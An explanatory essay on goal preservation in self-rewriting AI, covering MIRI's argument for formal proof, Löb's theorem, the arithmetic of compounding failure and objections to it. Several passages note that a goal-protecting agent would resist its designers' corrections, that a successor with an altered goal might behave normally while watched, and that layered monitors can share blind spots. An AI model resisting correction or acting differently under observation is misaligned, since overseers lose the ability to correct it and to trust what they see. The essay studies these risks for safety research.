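# Goal preservation in self-rewriting AI: the case for formal proof and the obstacle from Löb's theorem

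## Self-rewriting agents, goals and formal proof

In the theory of artificial intelligence, the problem of goal preservation is whether a program that can change its own code will still pursue its original goal after many changes. From 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studied the problem using mathematical logic, hoping to learn how a program could prove each change safe before making it.

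In this literature, an agent is a program that ranks outcomes and picks the actions it predicts will lead to the ones it ranks highest. The ranking is its goal. Researchers usually write the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Saying that an agent "wants" an outcome is shorthand for how it ranks outcomes and picks actions, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

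### Why an agent would keep its goal

The theory treats a rewrite, a change an agent makes to its own program, as building a successor. The agent writes a new program, starts it, and hands over control. The analysis is the same whether the successor runs on the same machine under the same name or in a separate robot. *Seeking Collaborators*, a recent research proposal, describes predecessor and successor as usually the same agent at different times.

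In one mathematical model from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the program that will act at the next step. An agent leaves itself unchanged by choosing its current program again.

Goal preservation means that a successor pursues the same goal as the agent that built it. An agent has a reason to want this because it chooses a successor the way it makes every other choice, by predicting the outcome and scoring it against its current goal. A successor with a different goal will usually score badly. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his March 2008 lecture, gave the example of a book-loving agent that, at an arsonist's suggestion, acquires the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against everything it had pursued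 before.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions, in which an agent would have reason to change its own utility function. The function might refer to its own stored copy, so that the agent scores well by changing that copy. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it predicts it will never use. And an agent in a conflict might gain by adding a desire for revenge, even when taking it would harm the agent itself, and showing its opponent the new code, because a credible threat would deter the opponent.

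Everitt and colleagues turned the general argument into theorems and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. Simplified, the value of doing *w* in the world and handing over to program *p* is

Q(w, p) = E[ u + γ · V(p) ]

where *u* is the utility of the next moment, V(p) is the value of everything after that with *p* making the choices, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future, and E is the average over what the agent predicts may happen. Much depends on which utility function supplies *u* and which program the agent assumes will be choosing later on.

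Suppose the agent uses its present utility function and correctly assumes that *p* will make the choices. Everitt and colleagues proved that if its first program is optimal by this measure, every later program it installs will choose equally well by the original goal in all the situations that arise. Hibbard had reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that rewrite themselves only for a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties at random.

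If instead the agent predicts the future as though its present program would keep choosing its actions, whatever it installs, then all rewrites look equally good and it may install a disastrous one by accident. An agent that scores the future by whatever utility function it will have at that time does best by installing one that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1, for the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its own utility function. If it scores the future by its future function, it makes the replacement and no longer has a reason to play chess. An agent that uses its present function leaves the bug alone, because it predicts that it would win fewer games after the replacement.

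A well-built agent therefore has a motive to keep its goal, but the theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite will do. Everitt and colleagues suggest relaxing that assumption in later work. An agent without that knowledge may try to preserve its goal and still install a faulty program.

### Three ways to go wrong

If the designers specified the goal badly, copying it perfectly does not help, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It may even do harm, because an agent that protects its goal will also resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

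A rewrite may alter the goal. A chess program that used to maximise games won might come out of a rewrite maximising pieces captured.

A self-rewriting agent may also keep its goal but become less competent at pursuing it. A chess program, for example, may still try to maximise wins but misjudge endgames. Everitt and colleagues describe a less obvious case. Exploring unfamiliar options usually lowers an agent's expected utility, so the agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. It then has no way to discover that its model of the world is wrong.

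The argument for proof concerns the altered goal. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda, similarly separates building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has from working out which goals to give it. In practice, an altered goal can be hard to distinguish from lost competence, since a chess program that prefers captures and one that misjudges endgames both lose games. But an incompetent successor with the right goal still has a reason to repair itself, whereas a competent one with the wrong goal has, by Omohundro's argument, every reason to pass that goal on intact.

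### The intelligence explosion

Human engineers could inspect each rewrite if there were only a handful, but the expectation of a very long series goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In this scenario, people choose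 only the first machine's goal, and the last machine's goal depends on every redesign in between.

### MIRI

MIRI based its research on Good's idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up AI development. He came to think that machines smarter than people would not share human values by default, and the institute turned to that problem. For years it put much of its effort into outreach, including an annual conference called the Singularity Summit and Yudkowsky's blog posts, which grew into the community site LessWrong.

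The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took its present name in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that the new name reflected a shift in priorities towards more technical research, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places the move from outreach to mathematics in the same year. Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, oversaw the change and interviewed many of the researchers involved.

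Marcello Herreshoff and Yudkowsky wrote the 2013 paper on self-modifying agents together. Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics graduate of the University of Vienna, was modelling human and animal behaviour at Bristol University when she came to MIRI's workshops. Fallenstein wrote much of the later work on the problem, often with Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as director. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, worked with the group on logics that assign probabilities to statements.

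### What a formal proof is

An agent could test a successor before handing over to it, but it could not predict everything a more intelligent successor will do, because an agent able to do that would already be as intelligent as the successor. It therefore has to reason from general properties of the successor's design. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, presents formal proof as the best available model of this abstract reasoning, but acknowledges that real agents are unlikely to rely on proofs alone.

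A formal system starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. The rules depend only on the form of the statements, so a computer can check a proof line by line without interpreting what the statements mean.

Peano arithmetic is the standard system for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Two of its axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. Another principle, induction, lets one conclude that a property holds for every number if it holds for 0 and always passes from a number to the next. Nothing here states outright that 0 + n = n for every n, with the zero on the left, but a proof is short:

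1. 0 + 0 = 0, by the first addition axiom.
2. Suppose 0 + k = k. By the second axiom, 0 + (k + 1) = (0 + k) + 1, and by the supposition this equals k + 1.
3. By induction, 0 + n = n for every n.

Lean, a widely used proof-checking program, has this theorem in its library as Nat.zero_add, proved by the same induction. The three lines cover every case, while a person testing numbers one at a time could confirm a million cases and still have infinitely many left.

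A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger condition. For example, a system whose only axiom is 2 + 2 = 5, with no rules for deriving anything else, is consistent but not sound.

In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, an interview by Muehlhauser, Fallenstein describes a toy agent that takes an action only after proving that the action leads to a good outcome. If the agent's proofs are sound, it will never install a successor that leads to a bad outcome. To install a successor that follows the same rule, the agent must go from knowing that the successor acts only on what it has proved to concluding that what the successor has proved is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, is an obstacle to that step.

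### What verification guarantees

Engineers already use proof on a smaller scale. Formal verification means proving, usually with a computer's help, that a program or chip design meets a written specification. The guarantee covers every input the specification allows, including those no tester would think of. Soares and Fallenstein give autopilot software as a case where people want that much reliability. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes applying the same discipline to programs that modify themselves, by requiring a proof for each modification.

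Muehlhauser objected in the interview that formal verification scales badly, because the computations become intractable and people need many hours to write a correct specification for a complicated system. Fallenstein agreed that this is why engineers apply it only to small parts of safety-critical systems, but expected future AIs to be able to prove theorems about all of their own components. Some of those theorems would be modest. For example, an agent might prove that its image-processing routine always finishes within a certain number of steps, but learn from experience how well the routine recognises images.

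Even a complete proof does not rule out errors in the specification. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order, but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The same kind of error can occur with a self-rewriting agent, because someone has to write down in a formal language what counts as pursuing the same goal.

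The proof also describes an ideal computer. Fallenstein pointed out that on a real one, a cosmic ray can hit a transistor and make the program go wrong. Fallenstein suggested proving the property for the ideal machine, then using error correction and ordinary probabilistic reasoning to make it extremely likely that the physical machine behaves the same way.

The surroundings are harder to specify. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to design an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have produced that design, and a proof about such a simulation would not have covered radio signals. The more kinds of situations a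 system has to handle, the more the model behind the proof may omit. Soares and Fallenstein think present techniques could ensure that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but they argue that verifying an artificial general that has to run a whole war would be an entirely different problem.

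## The argument that small failure chances add up over a billion rewrites

Yudkowsky wanted formal verification for self-rewriting AI because he expected a great many rewrites. A risk small enough to ignore in one rewrite can become near-certain failure over a billion, and he saw proof as a way to stop the risk from growing. He wanted it even though verification is slow and a proof covers only what its specification mentions.

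### Long proofs and short ones

In a September 2005 mailing-list comment explaining what he valued in proof, Yudkowsky conceded that a proof is never certain, since the axioms might contradict each other without anyone knowing. But he argued that if the system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten: "There are no independent sources of failure." Muehlhauser quoted the comment in a footnote he added in 2014 to MIRI's October 2013 post, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*.

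Checking proofs by hand doesn't have this property. Suppose each line has a one in a thousand chance of containing a mistake that the checker overlooks. A ten-line proof then has a 99% chance of containing no overlooked mistakes, but a ten-thousand-line proof has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance. Even short proofs can contain mistakes that checkers miss. Muehlhauser's example is a digital signature scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007 with a four-page proof. In 2009 Hwang and colleagues showed that the proof contained an unnoticed error and that an attacker could easily break the scheme.

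A computer applying fixed rules doesn't get tired or skip a line. Each rule derives only true statements from true ones, so if the axioms are true, every line of the proof is true. The checking program might have a bug, but a longer proof doesn't make that more likely.

### The chip analogy

The 2005 comment compared an AI's rewrites to processor designs. Yudkowsky (2006) developed the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a 2008 Oxford University Press book. His example was a chip with 155 million transistors, which its maker cannot patch after selling it. Mistakes are expensive even before the sale, because the first prototype of a chip costs millions, according to *Predicting Performance*, an article from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications.

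People and computers have to work together to prove such a design correct. No known algorithm could find the proof alone, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially and the search would outlast the universe. People are better at seeing how a proof should go, but nobody could read ten billion steps without missing an error. Engineers therefore choose the lemmas, intermediate results that break the proof into manageable pieces, and the computer verifies every step.

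Intel and other companies now routinely use mathematical proof to analyse chips, which people had thought unachievable twenty-five years earlier. The University of Oxford describes more than a decade of work by its Professor Melham with Intel engineers, who build a mathematical description of a chip and then analyse it by proof. Because the proofs are very large, the engineers use abstraction to pick out the features that matter.

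Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might be able both to invent large designs as human engineers do, without getting lost in the search, and to verify each step as reliably as a computer. He presented this as one way an AI could remain knowably stable in its goals through many rewrites.

Yudkowsky himself raised the objection that no general procedure can work out what an arbitrary program will do. No procedure can even tell, for every program, whether it multiplies numbers correctly, yet engineers build chips that multiply, because they deliberately choose designs they understand. Civil engineers likewise only have to vouch for the bridge they are building, and they can leave a safety margin. A self-rewriting agent would have the same freedom, since it could reject any successor it couldn't prove safe and look for another.

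### Where the billion comes from

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky described two ways an intelligence explosion might go. By default, he expected researchers with only a shallow understanding of their system to build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable on balance, but some may shift its values. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to guarantee that its rewrites preserve its values, and it permanently keeps whatever values it has at that point. In the outcome he hoped for, the AI never makes a change that might alter its values, because it uses techniques strong enough for "a billion sequential self-modifications".

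The figure of a billion looks like a round number for a very long series. Yudkowsky allowed in the same post that the explosion might take two years, and a billion rewrites in that time would be about sixteen a second. Most would presumably be small edits to a program rather than new designs.

He put the argument most bluntly in an online reply, written while MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, to critics who thought he was holding out for perfect safety. He answered that his concern was a *conditionally independent* chance of failure. This is the chance that a rewrite warps the goal after all the earlier ones have succeeded, and their success does not lower it. Over a billion rewrites, he wrote, any such chance adds up to about 1. He also thought that people who were content with a rough safety scheme they gave a 40% chance of working had not examined it closely enough to see that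 its chance of failure was close to 100%, not 60%.

Yudkowsky returned to the argument, more cautiously, in June 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post announcing a draft of his paper with Herreshoff. He wanted no significant part of the total probability of catastrophe to come from risk that accumulates with each rewrite, and wrote that he was not after a feeling of absolute safety. He also limited the claim to certain types of rewrite at some stages of an AI's development. The dangerous rewrites are changes to code that can affect how the AI represents or interprets its goals.

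Yudkowsky's 2013 post also improves on the 2005 condition by requiring the axioms to be true, which makes the system sound and not merely consistent.

That August, in the interview on the Löbian obstacle that MIRI published, Fallenstein said an AI would have a 99% chance of still following the same goals after billions of rewrites if each rewrite had less than a one in 100 billion chance of going wrong. She added that this condition was sufficient but not strictly necessary.

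### The arithmetic

Suppose each rewrite has a 10% chance of losing the agent's goal. The agent keeps the goal through one rewrite with probability 0.9, through two with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and through three with probability of about 0.73.

In general, let pᵢ be the chance that rewrite number *i* loses the goal, given that all the earlier ones kept it. The chance that the goal survives *N* rewrites is

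P(kept after N) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p_N)

This holds even if the rewrites influence one another, because each pᵢ already takes the earlier successes into account. If the risk is the same number *p* every time, the formula becomes

P(kept after N) = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

where the approximation is good for small *p*. The product *pN* is the important quantity. Ten times as many rewrites require a risk ten times smaller to give the same result.

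| Risk at each rewrite | Goal kept after 1,000 rewrites | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 99.9% | 37% | practically 0 |
| One in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |
| One in 100 billion | 99.999999% | 99.999% | 99% |

Most engineers would accept a one-in-a-million risk of failure for a single operation. An agent that runs that risk of losing its goal at every rewrite has even odds of having lost it after about 693,000 rewrites, and its chance of keeping the goal through a billion is about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵. If the risk per rewrite is a small number p, an agent that rewrites itself 1/p times will have one failure on average, and its chance of having none is about 1/e, or 37%.

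The last row contains Fallenstein's figure. For exactly a billion rewrites, one in 100 billion is very nearly the largest constant risk per rewrite that leaves a 99% chance of success. But she spoke of "billions", and after ten billion rewrites the same risk leaves a chance of about 90%.

The table also shows that Yudkowsky overstated the point when he wrote that *any* conditionally independent chance sums to about 1 over a billion rewrites. A risk of one in 100 billion adds up to only 1%. His claim holds for any fixed risk over an endless series, but over a billion rewrites it holds only for risks well above one in a billion. The same arithmetic helps explain his complaint about the 40% scheme. If the risks are equal and independent, a 40% chance of surviving a billion rewrites requires a risk of no more than about one in 1.1 billion at each. Someone who guesses 40% for the whole scheme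 may not realise that this implies such a low risk at every rewrite.

The risk might also fall as the agent gets better at checking its work. Suppose the first rewrite has a 1% chance of losing the goal and each later one has half the risk of the one before. The risks then add up to 2%, so the goal has about a 98% chance of surviving even if the rewrites never stop.

A slower fall may not be enough. Suppose rewrite *i* has a risk of 1/(100 + i), so that the risk starts just under 1% and has dropped below 0.1% by the thousandth rewrite. Most of the factors in the product cancel, leaving

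P(kept after N) = 100 / (100 + N)

which is about one in 10 million after a billion rewrites. Over an endless series, the goal has a chance of surviving only if the risks add up to a finite total. Whether a real agent's risks would fall fast enough for that is one of the points critics dispute.

### Shared risk and separate risk

Yudkowsky wanted an AI's rewrites to be like printed copies of a page, where a typesetting mistake appears in every copy but printing more copies adds no new mistakes. Scribes copying the page by hand may introduce a new error each time, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of copies.

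Suppose an agent proves every rewrite safe from the same axioms and against the same specification. If the axioms are true and the specification captures the goal, then every rewrite keeps the goal, including the billionth. If the axioms or the specification are wrong, the proofs may be worthless from the beginning. The designers take that risk once for the whole series. If *s* is the shared risk and *p* is whatever separate risk remains at each rewrite, the formula becomes

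P(kept after N) = (1 − s)(1 − p)^N

Proof is meant to bring *p* down to zero, or so close to zero that a billion rewrites make no difference. The chance of success is then 1 − s for any *N*. With a shared risk of 1%, the agent has a 99% chance of keeping its goal whether it rewrites itself once or a billion times. With a separate risk of 1% at each rewrite, the chance falls to 37% after a hundred rewrites and about 0.004% after a thousand.

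Muehlhauser's MIRI post has an example of shared risk from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption system only by factoring a very large number, which mathematicians assume to be hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's formal model of an attacker had left this out, and everyone who used the system had the same weakness.

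The 1% is an illustration, and the real shared risk could be much higher. Muehlhauser thought specifying what a good AI should do was much harder than specifying what a secure cipher should do, because the AI specification requires a good deal of philosophy. Proof doesn't reduce the risk of a wrong specification. If that risk is 50%, an agent that proves every rewrite still has at most a 50% chance of success. With proof, though, the shared risk doesn't grow with each rewrite, so the designers can concentrate on the axioms and the specification before the first one.

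The calculation also assumes that an agent can keep using the same axioms to approve one successor after another, and Löb's theorem makes that difficult.

### Deterministic chips and hardware faults

Yudkowsky thought the independent risk of failure at each rewrite could be near zero because the early rewrites happen inside a computer chip. A chip is very nearly deterministic, so the same program and input lead to the same steps and output. The agent can read all the code of both its own program and the proposed successor, and whatever it proves about that code also holds when the code runs.

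Most of the world is less deterministic. An agent can only estimate whether a machine will wear out or a person will keep a promise, and each new estimate can be wrong in its own way. If the safety of every rewrite depended on a new estimate of this kind, the separate risks would add up again. Yudkowsky therefore claimed only that self-modification would take place in a highly deterministic environment "at least in initial stages".

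Hardware faults are a separate risk that does add up over many rewrites, because a cosmic ray that hits a transistor may spoil one rewrite without affecting the next. Fallenstein relied on error correction to deal with such faults.

A simple form of error correction shows why this can work. Let three machines carry out the same computation and accept the answer that at least two of them agree on. If each machine has a chance *q* of a fault during a rewrite, and the faults are unconnected, the chance that two or more machines fail together is

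3q² − 2q³

If *q* is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion. Over a billion rewrites the risk adds up to 0.3%, whereas a single machine would almost certainly have failed at some point. With five machines, at least three have to fail together, and the risk for the whole series drops to about one in 100 million. These figures assume that the vote-counting circuit works perfectly, so a real design would have to protect that circuit too.

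Running the successor on three machines doesn't help if its code is wrong, because all three will run the same faulty program and produce the same bad result. An agent would need proof to rule out design mistakes and error correction to deal with hardware faults.

### The premises

Laid out in full, the case for proof depends on four claims:

1. The agent will make a very large number of rewrites to the parts of itself that determine its goal.
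2. Without proof or something like it, each of these rewrites has its own chance of losing the goal, and earlier successes do not make that chance small enough to ignore.
3. An agent that loses its goal will not get it back.
4. Nothing except formal proof, or something very like it, can provide enough confidence in each rewrite to keep the total risk low.

The expectation that an AI would rewrite itself many times comes from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky restricts the argument to rewrites of code that affects the AI's goals, which might be only a small fraction of a billion total rewrites.

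Human values are relatively steady, but on the view Muehlhauser and Fallenstein took, this is poor evidence that an AI's rewrites would be safe. People often feel that they change themselves all the time without losing their goals, and they may expect an AI to do the same. Muehlhauser replied in the MIRI interview that people's values do change, and that people modify themselves very little. His own move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism changed how he weighed evidence, but as far as anyone knows, his brain kept learning from rewards by the same algorithm. Fallenstein expected a self-improving AI to change its design much more fundamentally than evolution had changed the human brain in five million years.

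The formula assumes that an agent that loses its goal never recovers it. Fallenstein accepted that an AI could recover from a mistake in its image processing, but she did not expect it to rely on experience for the code that checks whether future rewrites follow the same goals. If that code is faulty, it may approve further faulty rewrites. By Omohundro's argument, a competent successor with a different goal also has a reason to protect that goal.

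Fallenstein also gave the strongest version of the claim that only proof is enough. She argued that an early rewrite must keep working as intended once the AI is far more intelligent than people and operates well beyond Earth, and that the designers can't simulate those conditions without already having the AI's resources. She said formally verified proof was the only known way to be extremely confident about such situations in advance. Yudkowsky had been more tentative when he wrote about chips in 2006, and in June 2013 he still wrote only that "something like mathematical reasoning may be appropriate" for some rewrites.

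## Objections to the compounding-failure argument

Yudkowsky's complaint about the 40% scheme was a response to *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post by Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala. They had argued that if a perfectly safe design had only a 10% chance of success, it would be better to try for one that was 40% safe and had a 40% chance of success. On those numbers, the imperfect design has a 16% chance of being both successful and safe, against 10% for the perfect one, but the comparison fails if Yudkowsky's complaint is right.

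Readers on LessWrong raised several objections to the compounding-failure argument, and Christiano later raised more on his blog. The calculations below use illustrative numbers because nobody has measured these risks for a real agent.

### The risk may fall

Jonah Sinick, a LessWrong contributor, replied to Yudkowsky that the risk could fall with each rewrite, for example from 0.01 at the first to 0.001 at the second and 0.0001 at the third. Even if this pattern continues forever, the risks add up to only about 0.011.

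Another commenter asked how the risks could fall if they were statistically independent. Independent risks can differ in size, just as two independent dice can have different numbers of sides, but something still has to make the risks fall. The commenter could imagine this happening if people or lesser AIs solved many problems for the agent over a long period, but thought it implausible that the agent would get either the help or the time.

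Sinick expected the fall to happen by default. He compared a self-improving AI to the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time and now grows fairly reliably, and he expected the economy's "goal" of raising GDP to become steadily more stable. One reply was that the comparison would become interesting if someone showed how an economy could build another economy whose prices all still derived from the same basic values. The two cases also differ in practice, because anyone can look up whether GDP rose last year, while a change in an AI's goal may go unnoticed.

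If the risk falls because the agent gets better at checking its work, its first rewrites are the riskiest, because it is least capable when it makes them. In Sinick's series, the first rewrite carries 90% of the total risk. Suppose the first rewrite has a 30% chance of losing the goal instead of 1%, and the risk still falls tenfold with each rewrite. The goal then has only a 68% chance of surviving the whole series, even though the risk is below one in a million by the seventh rewrite. Nearly all of the total risk comes from the first two rewrites.

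The risk per rewrite might also stop falling. One commenter imagined an agent that accepts a risk of one in 10 billion at every rewrite because reducing it further would waste computing power. Over a billion rewrites, the chance of losing the goal would be about 10%, and over 100 billion the loss would be almost certain. A more capable agent is better at checking its successors, but those successors are also more capable and therefore harder to check. Sinick's arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the risk starting low and continuing to fall.

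### A later generation may repair the fault

A commenter on Fox and Sotala's post objected that a bug left by the original designers won't necessarily last through a billion rewrites, because the fourth or tenth generation might fix it. The commenter cited Google and hedge funds as complex, messy systems that were growing towards machine intelligence while trying to preserve what they valued.

A model with two states shows how much repair could help. At any moment the agent's goal is either intact or wrong. Each rewrite corrupts an intact goal with probability *a* and restores a wrong one with probability *r*. If wₙ is the chance that the goal is wrong after *n* rewrites, then

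wₙ₊₁ = wₙ(1 − r) + (1 − wₙ)a

and over a long series this settles at a/(a + r). With an error rate of 0.01 and a repair rate of 0.5, the goal is wrong about 2% of the time, however many rewrites the agent makes. With a repair rate of 0, the chance that the goal is wrong reaches 63% after a hundred rewrites and 99.996% after a thousand, and it keeps approaching certainty.

Other commenters doubted that the repair rate would be anywhere near 0.5 for the faults that matter. Like Fallenstein, they pointed to the code that judges rewrites, where a bug may cause the agent to misidentify bugs.

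Another reply was that even if a series of half-random corrections tends to produce an agent that pursues some goal effectively, it has no particular tendency to produce an agent with the original goal. The agent may well learn what its designers intended, but on this view that only adds a fact to its picture of the world, like the mass of the Moon, and doesn't change what the agent pursues.

The risk still compounds if even a few errors can't be repaired. If the rates stay at 0.01 and 0.5 but one error in a hundred disables the agent's ability to notice it, the agent has about a 38% chance of getting through 10,000 rewrites without permanently losing its goal, and about a one in 18,000 chance of getting through 100,000. Repairable errors may also do harm. Over a billion rewrites, the goal would go wrong nearly ten million times, for two rewrites on average, and a powerful agent might do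 something irreversible during one of those periods.

The repairs don't have to come from the faulty agent. One commenter recommended surrounding an AI with several fallible layers of security, so that a fault would have to get past all of them. Yudkowsky accepted monitors as a fallback that might reveal an unsafe approach early enough for its designers to abandon it, but he thought it was suicidal to fix the detected fault and declare the AI back on track. They disagree partly about what a detected fault implies about undetected ones.

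### Failures may share a cause

Another commenter on the same post argued that the failures can't be independent, because they all depend on whether the design has a flaw that corrupts rewrites. If rewrites 3, 4, 5 and 7 go wrong, the design certainly has such a flaw, while a serious flaw becomes less likely if the first ten go well.

Suppose there are even odds that a design is sound or that it has a flaw that corrupts the goal in 20% of rewrites. A sound design always gets through ten rewrites with its goal intact, while a flawed one does so with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the design is flawed after ten clean rewrites is

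0.5 × 0.107 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.107) ≈ 10%

The risk at the next rewrite is about 2%, down from 10% at the beginning. Earlier successes have lowered it, which could not happen if the chance of failure were "conditionally independent", as Yudkowsky describes it.

The long-run result changes even more. Treating the initial 10% as a fresh risk at every rewrite gives the goal a 0.003% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. The true figure is 50%, and it stays there through later rewrites, because almost every flawed design has failed by then and sound designs never fail.

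Christiano's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* makes a similar point about software. A typical change to a program consists of many small features, and software often fails, but the number of features doesn't make failure overwhelmingly likely. Christiano adds that failures of related changes are highly correlated. If a release had a thousand features that failed independently, each feature's risk of failure would have to be below one in 9,500 for the whole release to work nine times out of ten. When failures are correlated, each feature can have a much higher risk.

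However, clean rewrites are good evidence only against common flaws, as the commenter who raised the objection acknowledged. The table gives the chance that the design has each of two flaws, starting from even odds.

| Clean rewrites so far | Flaw that corrupts 20% of rewrites | Flaw that corrupts one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | just under 50% |
| 30 | 0.1% | just under 50% |
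| 1 million | practically 0 | 27% |

A design with the rare flaw is as certain to lose its goal over a billion rewrites as one with the common flaw, but ten or thirty successful rewrites provide almost no evidence about whether a design has the rare flaw. The calculation also assumes that an observer can tell whether a rewrite preserved the goal. If a successor with an altered goal behaves normally while someone is watching, all the early rewrites will look successful.

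Shared causes also weaken layered security. Three monitors that each miss 10% of faults together miss 0.1% if they fail independently. But if they share a blind spot that covers 5% of faults, they miss about 5%, and adding a fourth monitor with the same blind spot hardly helps. Yudkowsky's refusal to patch and continue makes sense if most faults have a common source, because the first fault to trigger an alarm then suggests there are others.

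Under this objection, loss is no longer nearly certain but depends on whether the design is sound. Yudkowsky wanted proof for the same purpose, so that the only remaining risk would be one the designers take once. Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on machine learning, thought that a martingale, a kind of random process, might link the failures without using logic. If a design can be sound without proofs, its designers still need some other reason to believe that theirs is.

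### There may be few risky rewrites

Yudkowsky's arithmetic also depends on a long series of rewrites. Sinick asked why an AI would need billions of successive rewrites when people manage without them. Yudkowsky replied to a different part of Sinick's comment, about the purpose of MIRI's model.

Sinick also doubted that the rewrites would be small. The 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff compares an agent's rewrite to a person fitting stronger arms to lift paving stones. Sinick thought the paper's long chain of similar agents was like lengthening your arms by grafting on slivers of tissue one at a time, when it would be more natural to grow a long pair in a laboratory and attach them in one operation. Yudkowsky answered that some rewrites would be large, but that many gains might come from small ones. He wanted a standard check so that, after a small local change, the agent would have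 to redo only a small part of the check.

Christiano thought that "tens" was the most extreme realistic figure for the number of successive self-improvements, and that talk of "billions" was misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply an AI's efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or nearly 14. An AI that does most of the design work and has become 14 times better at it can replace whatever methods it started with. He did not think bugs before that stage would be catastrophic, because people would still be doing most of the work.

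An AI could also save up small changes and install them together. Suppose it waits until the saved changes would make it 30% faster. In the worst case, it could have been working 1.3 times as fast for the whole wait, so it runs at 1/1.3, or about 77%, of its possible speed. The loss is therefore less than 25%, and probably much less, since the small gains would have arrived gradually.

If an AI rewrites itself thirty times, a 99% chance of keeping its goal requires a risk of losing it of about one in 3,000 per rewrite, instead of Fallenstein's one in 100 billion. Engineers might be able to show by testing and inspection that the risk is as low as one in 3,000, but no feasible number of tests could show that it is as low as one in 100 billion.

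A commenter thought 30% was a large gain even for a major software change in machine learning. With gains of only 1%, an AI needs about 264 improvements to become 14 times as efficient, and the permitted risk per improvement falls to about one in 26,000. That is still far higher than the risk permitted for a billion improvements.

But grouping a billion small edits into thirty packages, with about 33 million in each, leaves the total risk unchanged if every edit carries its own separate risk. Packaging reduces the risk only if each package is checked as a whole or if failures share causes, and Christiano relied on both. He thought an AI would find it particularly easy to oversee a successor only slightly more productive than itself, by listening to its arguments and evaluating its finished work.

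Steinhardt thought MIRI separated self-modification too sharply from everything else an AI does. He argued that almost any form of learning is self-modification and that existing algorithms modify themselves all the time. Taken literally, this view makes the number of rewrites enormous, but it also makes rewriting look ordinary, because a program that adjusts its estimate of tomorrow's temperature has changed itself without endangering anything.

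One objection is that most learning can't change an agent's goal. A chess program that learns a new opening still tries to win. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, separates improvements to hardware, learning, code and the goal system, and argues that small gains at several levels could add up to a mild form of superintelligence even without recursive self-improvement. An agent could improve a great deal through faster chips and better data without changing its goal system. Changes to the code are harder to classify, because a new way of representing the world may alter how the agent interprets its goal even if the goal's text stays the same.

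This reply also assumes that the goal is stored separately from the rest of the program. In a trained neural network, the same numerical weights produce both the skills and whatever goal the network has, so an update meant to improve a skill may also affect the goal. For such a system, Steinhardt's observation supports the compounding argument more than it undermines it.

An agent might also decide not to rewrite itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) applies the familiar arguments that AI endangers people to an AI considering its own improvement. The AI has reason to avoid creating an improved system, which would be more capable and might not share its goals. Salib thinks that AIs able to improve themselves will probably recognise this risk, but that some may lack the other abilities needed to see it and others may solve the problem and improve safely. Agents that can't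 see the risk are also the most likely to install a faulty successor, so the reasoning Salib describes would prevent many rewrites by careful agents but few by careless ones. Competition could also push a careful agent into a rewrite it would otherwise refuse.
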